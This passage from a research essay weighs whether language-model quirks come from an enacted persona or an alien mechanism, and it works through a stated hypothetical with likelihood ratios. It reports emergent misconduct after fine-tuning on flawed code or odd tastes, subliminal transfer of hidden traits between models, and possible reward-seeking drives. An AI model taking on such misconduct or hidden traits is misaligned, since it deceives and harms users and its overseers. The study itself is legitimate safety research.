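Neither reading rules out any result, but a supporter of either should be able to name results that would be very unlikely if it were true, perhaps with a probability below 5%. Some candidates follow, with a check that would rule out the most obvious excuse.

| Reading | Result it should make very unlikely | Check to make first |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A preference depends on how the same text is split into tokens | The model understands the text under both splits |
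| Persona | Traits that raters judged unrelated change as much as the related ones | The model is able to show the related traits |
| Persona | The model pursues the same goal whatever character it plays, although few of those characters would have it | The model plays the characters convincingly in other ways |
| Persona | Broad malice follows from training on answers that blind raters consider innocent | Similar training on ordinary answers has no such effect |
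| Alien | People who know only the Assistant's character predict its conduct in new, high-pressure situations as well as they predict a person's | The model doesn't recognise the situations as tests |
| Alien | Removing the representation of a character also removes the quirk, and other abilities survive | Removing random directions has no such effect |
| Alien, if the drive is for reward | Reversing the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards leaves its conduct unchanged | The model accepted the new beliefs |

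Researchers may already have found a case of malice after innocent training. *Position* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on aesthetic or scatological preferences, without any malicious content. Each model gave 1,200 answers to the usual questions about emergent misalignment. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after the scatological training. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on misaligned code.

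A supporter of the persona reading could again explain the malice by saying that the training answers sound like a contrarian's. To make this explanation testable, the supporter should have blind raters read the answers and describe the person who wrote them. If the raters describe a contrarian, other contrarian traits should also have become more common in the model. If they describe someone harmless with odd tastes, and training on ordinary tastes doesn't produce similar rates of malice, the result counts against the persona reading.

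## Combining the tests into a verdict

No well-known quirk has been through all six tests. The table below covers five quirks, and "not tested" means none of the studies discussed so far reports a result.

| Quirk | Human data | Tokenization | Starting weights | Coherence | Other families | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted letters | Not tested | Separating the letters removed a fifth of one model's errors | Not tested | Not tested | Present in many | Already in base models |
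| Yes-no bias in moral choices | Much weaker in people | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Present in many, in different forms | In Llama 3.1's chatbot version, not its base model |
| Owl preference acquired from numbers | Not tested | Not tested | Much stronger when shared | Related preferences change together | Present in most families tried | Fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers |
| Goblin metaphors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Several creatures increased, other traits unreported | Not tested | Reward for a nerdy style |
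| Broad misconduct after insecure-code training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly coherent | Present in GPT-4o and some Qwen models | Fine-tuning on flawed code |

Half of the 30 cells are empty, and researchers did not choose the other half at random. They tested tokenization on letter counting because they already suspected it was the cause, and starting weights on subliminal learning because a theorem gave them reason to suspect those weights. An empty cell has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

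A test that finds no effect can be as uninformative as an empty cell. Huang found three models with almost no overall pull towards the word "yes" or "no", each for a different reason. GPT-5.4-mini was steady even on dilemmas where it was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash had a pull towards "no" that was nearly cancelled out by a pull towards the first option on the page. Claude Opus 5 was so decisive at maximum reasoning that the test could hardly have detected a pull. Only GPT-5.4-mini's result is good evidence that the bias is absent.

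### Verdicts on content, mechanism and route

| Quirk | Content | Mechanism | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted letters | Unclassified, since a wrong number suits almost any character | Probably alien | Unclassified |
| Yes-no bias | Human-like in one answer, odd across a pair | Alien in Claude Sonnet 4.5, unclassified in GPT-5.6-Luna | Unclassified |
| Owl preference | Human-like | Unclassified | Alien |
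| Goblin metaphors | Human-like | Unclassified | Probably alien |
| Misconduct after insecure code | Human-like | Probably human-like | Probably human-like |

The verdict on letter mistakes depends on whether the model miscounts letters or misplaces them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on counting letters and on giving a letter's position in a word. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Models were worse at finding a letter's first position when the letter was inside a long token (−0.23). Tokenization therefore explains misplaced letters better than miscounted ones. The mechanism of miscounting still looks alien, mainly because Datta and colleagues found that late components of small models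 suppress a correct count.

The yes-no bias should be judged separately for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's total bias moved 0.70 closer to zero when it reasoned at length, so its pull towards the word "no" looks like a reflex that deliberation can correct. GPT-5.6-Luna kept about half of its pull towards the affirmative verdict at its highest reasoning setting. Nobody has checked whether other agreeable traits accompany that pull.

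For the owl preference, the mechanism is hard to classify because the evidence on context fits both readings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction named Qwen instead. The name might select a character, and this explanation is supported by the fact that almost nothing transferred when gibberish replaced the instruction. But for cats and eagles, the researchers recovered most of the effect by switching on the student's adapter only at the word "Qwen", which could equally be a habit attached to a familiar word.

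The case for a human-like mechanism is strongest for the misconduct that follows insecure-code training, because that misconduct depends on how the model represents the speaker. The mechanism is only probably human-like, since training on harmless but odd tastes also seems to produce some malice.

### Multiplying the ratios

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator has run all six tests on the cooking assistant's grandmother stories and wants to know what mechanism produces them. The persona reading is that the model is enacting a sentimental character, while the alien reading is that it has a learned drive for high ratings. The investigator starts by giving the two readings even odds.

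| Test | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Food bloggers tell such stories at a similar rate | 3 |
| Tokenization | The stories survive a different split of "sourdough" | 1.5 |
| Starting weights | The stories return in some reruns and not in others | 1 |
| Coherence | The model also recommends kneading by hand more often | 4 |
| Other families | Two other developers' assistants tell the stories | 1.2 |
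| Origin | Most of the increase came during reinforcement learning | 0.5 |

Multiplying gives 3 × 1.5 × 1 × 4 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 10.8. Odds of 10.8 to 1 for the persona reading correspond to a probability of 10.8 ÷ 11.8, or about 92%.

That is too high, because multiplication is only correct if knowing one result wouldn't change how likely the others are. Here, a drive for ratings could produce the results of both the human comparison and the coherence test, if the raters liked homely warmth. So on the alien reading, the first result makes the second more likely.

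| | Persona reading | Alien reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bloggers | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Related traits increase | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Both, if independent | 48% | 4% | 12 |
| Both, allowing for the raters' taste | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The two results are jointly worth 5 instead of 12. We can also calculate this in two steps:

joint ratio = ratio for the first result × ratio for the second, given the first

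Given that the stories match the bloggers', the probability of coherent traits is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83% on the persona reading and 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50% on the alien reading. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.7, not 4, so the two findings together multiply the odds by about 5 (3 × 1.7). This lowers the combined odds from 10.8 to 4.5 and the probability of the persona reading from 92% to 82%.

The verdict is also sensitive to each guess. If the tokenization ratio should have been 0.75 instead of 1.5, the odds halve to 2.25 and the probability drops to 69%. If the origin ratio was also twice what it should have been, the probability drops to 53%, which barely supports a verdict. Publishing the separate ratios lets a reader who disagrees with one of them redo the calculation.

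An investigator could estimate a joint ratio by testing models whose quirks have a known cause. Suppose researchers train 20 models to play a character and 20 to maximize a score, and give all of them both tests. If ten of the first group and two of the second pass both, the joint ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The estimate is rough with groups this small, since it would fall to 3.3 if one more model in the second group passed both tests.

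### Which tests overlap

The tests for starting weights and other model families overlap because a model from another family always has different starting weights, and usually a different tokenizer too. Models of different sizes within a family also have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues passed animal preferences between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which cannot share an initialization because their layers differ in size. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 1.9 percentage points, the same as between models of equal size that differed only in their initialization. An investigator who treated the weak transfer to a larger model as separate evidence about size and about starting weights might be counting the same cause twice.

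The human comparison and coherence tests can also overlap if the same raters choose both the comparison group and the expected traits. A rater who thinks of the assistant as a grandmotherly blogger will make both tests easier to pass. Using different raters for each test removes this problem, but not the overlap caused by the model's training.

Results can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Recurrence across families, for example, is more informative once we know that people don't share the quirk. Multiplying two separate ratios would miss this, so we should estimate how probable each new result was given everything already known.

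### When the tests disagree

Sometimes a disagreement between tests disappears when the investigator narrows the claim. Huang's results are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, favours the word "no" whatever it means, but calling the yes-no bias either human-like or alien summarises them poorly. Similarly, the owl preference can be human-like in its content and alien in the route that produced it.

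The same test may also give different results in two studies because the mechanisms being tested differ. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found that the importance of shared starting weights depends on which part of a model carries the trait. In a small image classifier, where the hidden layers carried it, transfer depended on shared starting weights, and Madl could predict the strength of transfer from the direction of the student's first training step.

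Madl trained student models to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, leaving out the token for a company that the teacher favoured. The students' probability for that company still rose to 0.40 on average. This transfer did not depend on shared starting weights, because it relied on similarities between tokens in the output layer, which are much alike in separately trained models. A tendency to agree with the user, however, passed mainly through the hidden layers. So even if one preference passes between models with different starting weights, other hidden traits may not. Madl's students learned from probabilities, so the result may not apply to a preference for owls learned from written numbers.

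If narrowing the claim doesn't help, the investigator should run the test for which the readings predict the most different results. If the odds for the cooking assistant are 4.5 to 1 and there is money for one more experiment, the investigator could look for the stories in another model family, or check whether the assistant still recommends kneading by hand when it expects to be scored only on brevity.

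| Experiment | Probability of a positive result, persona reading | Same, alien reading | Persona reading after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family | 70% | 60% | 84% | 77% |
| Scoring for brevity | 85% | 25% | 94% | 47% |

The second experiment is the better use of the money, even if it costs several times as much, because only its result could change the verdict.

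It is sensible to leave a quirk unclassified when reasonable people assign ratios that lead to opposite verdicts and no practical test would change that. "Unclassified" means that the evidence is insufficient, not that the quirk is half human-like. The investigator should say which result would be enough to classify the quirk.

### Why a tally of quirks is misleading

Adding up the verdicts doesn't show that a model is, say, 70% human-like, because people don't collect quirks at random. Suppose a model has 900 human-like quirks and 100 alien ones. If people report 1% of the human-like quirks, which are easy to overlook, and 30% of the alien ones, the published list will have 9 human-like entries and 30 alien ones. About 77% of the list will be alien, compared with 10% of the model's quirks.

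The goblin case shows that which quirks get investigated can depend on what one person notices. OpenAI included "goblin" and "gremlin" in its first check of verbal tics because a safety researcher had seen the model use them a few times and asked for them to be included. Raccoons and pigeons turned up only in a later search. If a model had overused "moreover" as much, it might never have been publicly investigated.

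How well known a weakness is is also a poor guide to its severity. Counting a given letter, as in the strawberry question, was the easiest of the four tasks in *CharBench*. The seven models averaged 77% on it, but only 32% on finding a letter's last position in a word, a weakness that has attracted much less attention.

The bias can favour the persona reading too. A remark about "our ancestors" is so ordinary that many readers won't notice a machine made it, but researchers looking for personas will record it. The search for features inside a network may be skewed in the same direction, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. We can't tell which way a list is skewed without knowing how it was compiled.

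A tally also depends on how we divide behaviour into quirks. Goblins, gremlins, trolls and ogres could count as one quirk or four, and a model with thousands of glitch tokens could have thousands of alien quirks or one. Failures that look separate may also share a cause. For example, some models do badly at letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. One group of researchers took this as a sign that the models can't reason by analogy, while another replied that the puzzles require counting, which the models do poorly. If the second group is right, listing bad analogies and bad counting as separate quirks counts the same weakness twice.

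A fairer method is to sample first and classify afterwards. The investigator could draw 5,000 replies at random from ordinary use and identify every word, claim and formatting habit that is much more common in them than in the base model's output or in human replies to the same prompts. Blind raters could then classify all of these, including the dull ones. The resulting proportions of human-like and alien quirks would apply to that model's quirks in ordinary use. They wouldn't describe the whole model, because quirks are by definition unintended and most of what an assistant does is what its developers intended.

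### Which reading should bear the burden of proof

With so many cells empty, the verdict often depends on the starting odds. The invented evidence about the cooking assistant raises the probability of the persona reading from 50% to 82%. Someone who put the burden of proof on that reading, with starting odds of 1 to 4, would reach only 53% from the same evidence.

Comparative psychologists have argued about such starting points for more than a century, because they also have to decide when behaviour that looks human has a human-like cause. The best-known rule is Morgan's canon, which C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. For example, a dog that opens a gate may have learned by trial and error, without understanding how the latch works.

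Applied to language models, the canon doesn't clearly favour either reading. An enacted character is a richer explanation of the goblins than a verbal habit, so the persona reading needs more evidence. But a hidden drive is also a richer explanation than a habit, so it needs more evidence too. A pull towards the word "no" counts as alien because it has no close human counterpart, but it is much less than a model having purposes of its own. Evidence of an alien computation is therefore not enough to establish an alien drive.

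The primatologist Frans de Waal, by contrast, argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. This works for chimpanzees and people because both inherited their brains from a common ancestor. A language model learned from human text but did not inherit a human brain, so its training is a good reason to expect human-like content but a much weaker reason to expect a human-like mechanism.

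Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against holding models to human standards without justification, and describe two common mistakes. The first is to assume that a model which fails a task must lack the ability being tested. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still fail to remove a mark on its body because it doesn't care about the mark. Similarly, a model may fail because of the question's format, because it had too little room to reason, or because one process inside it interferes with another. Such interference may explain the miscounted letters.

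Unequal test conditions can also make a model's quirk look alien when it isn't. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". People compare animals or machines with an idealised human, excusing human errors as lapses but treating a model's errors as proof of its nature. The remedy is to use actual human performance, including mistakes, as the standard.

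The second mistake that Millière and Rathkopf describe is to deny that a model has an ability because the model does the task differently from a person. A network that adds any two numbers correctly by an unfamiliar method can still add. This argument is convincing for abilities, where what matters is reliable success. It is less helpful for motives, because success in every test so far doesn't settle what a model will do in a new situation. An alien mechanism weakens predictions based on how kind people behave, even though it doesn't make the model's kindness fake.

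They also accept that research has to begin with human abilities, as a guide to what to look for rather than a standard a model must meet. By the same logic, the persona reading is a good source of first hypotheses, because it leads to specific predictions about which traits should appear together. But that isn't a reason to prefer it to other readings when nobody has tested those predictions.

The fairest default is therefore "unclassified", and anyone who wants to replace it should provide the evidence. A supporter of the persona reading should show that other traits change along with the quirk, and that removing the model's representation of the character weakens the quirk. A supporter of the alien reading should first rule out an unfair comparison or a lack of ability, then show that the behaviour depends on something that would not affect a person. If the claim is about a drive, the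 supporter should also show that the model pursues the same goal by different means in different settings.
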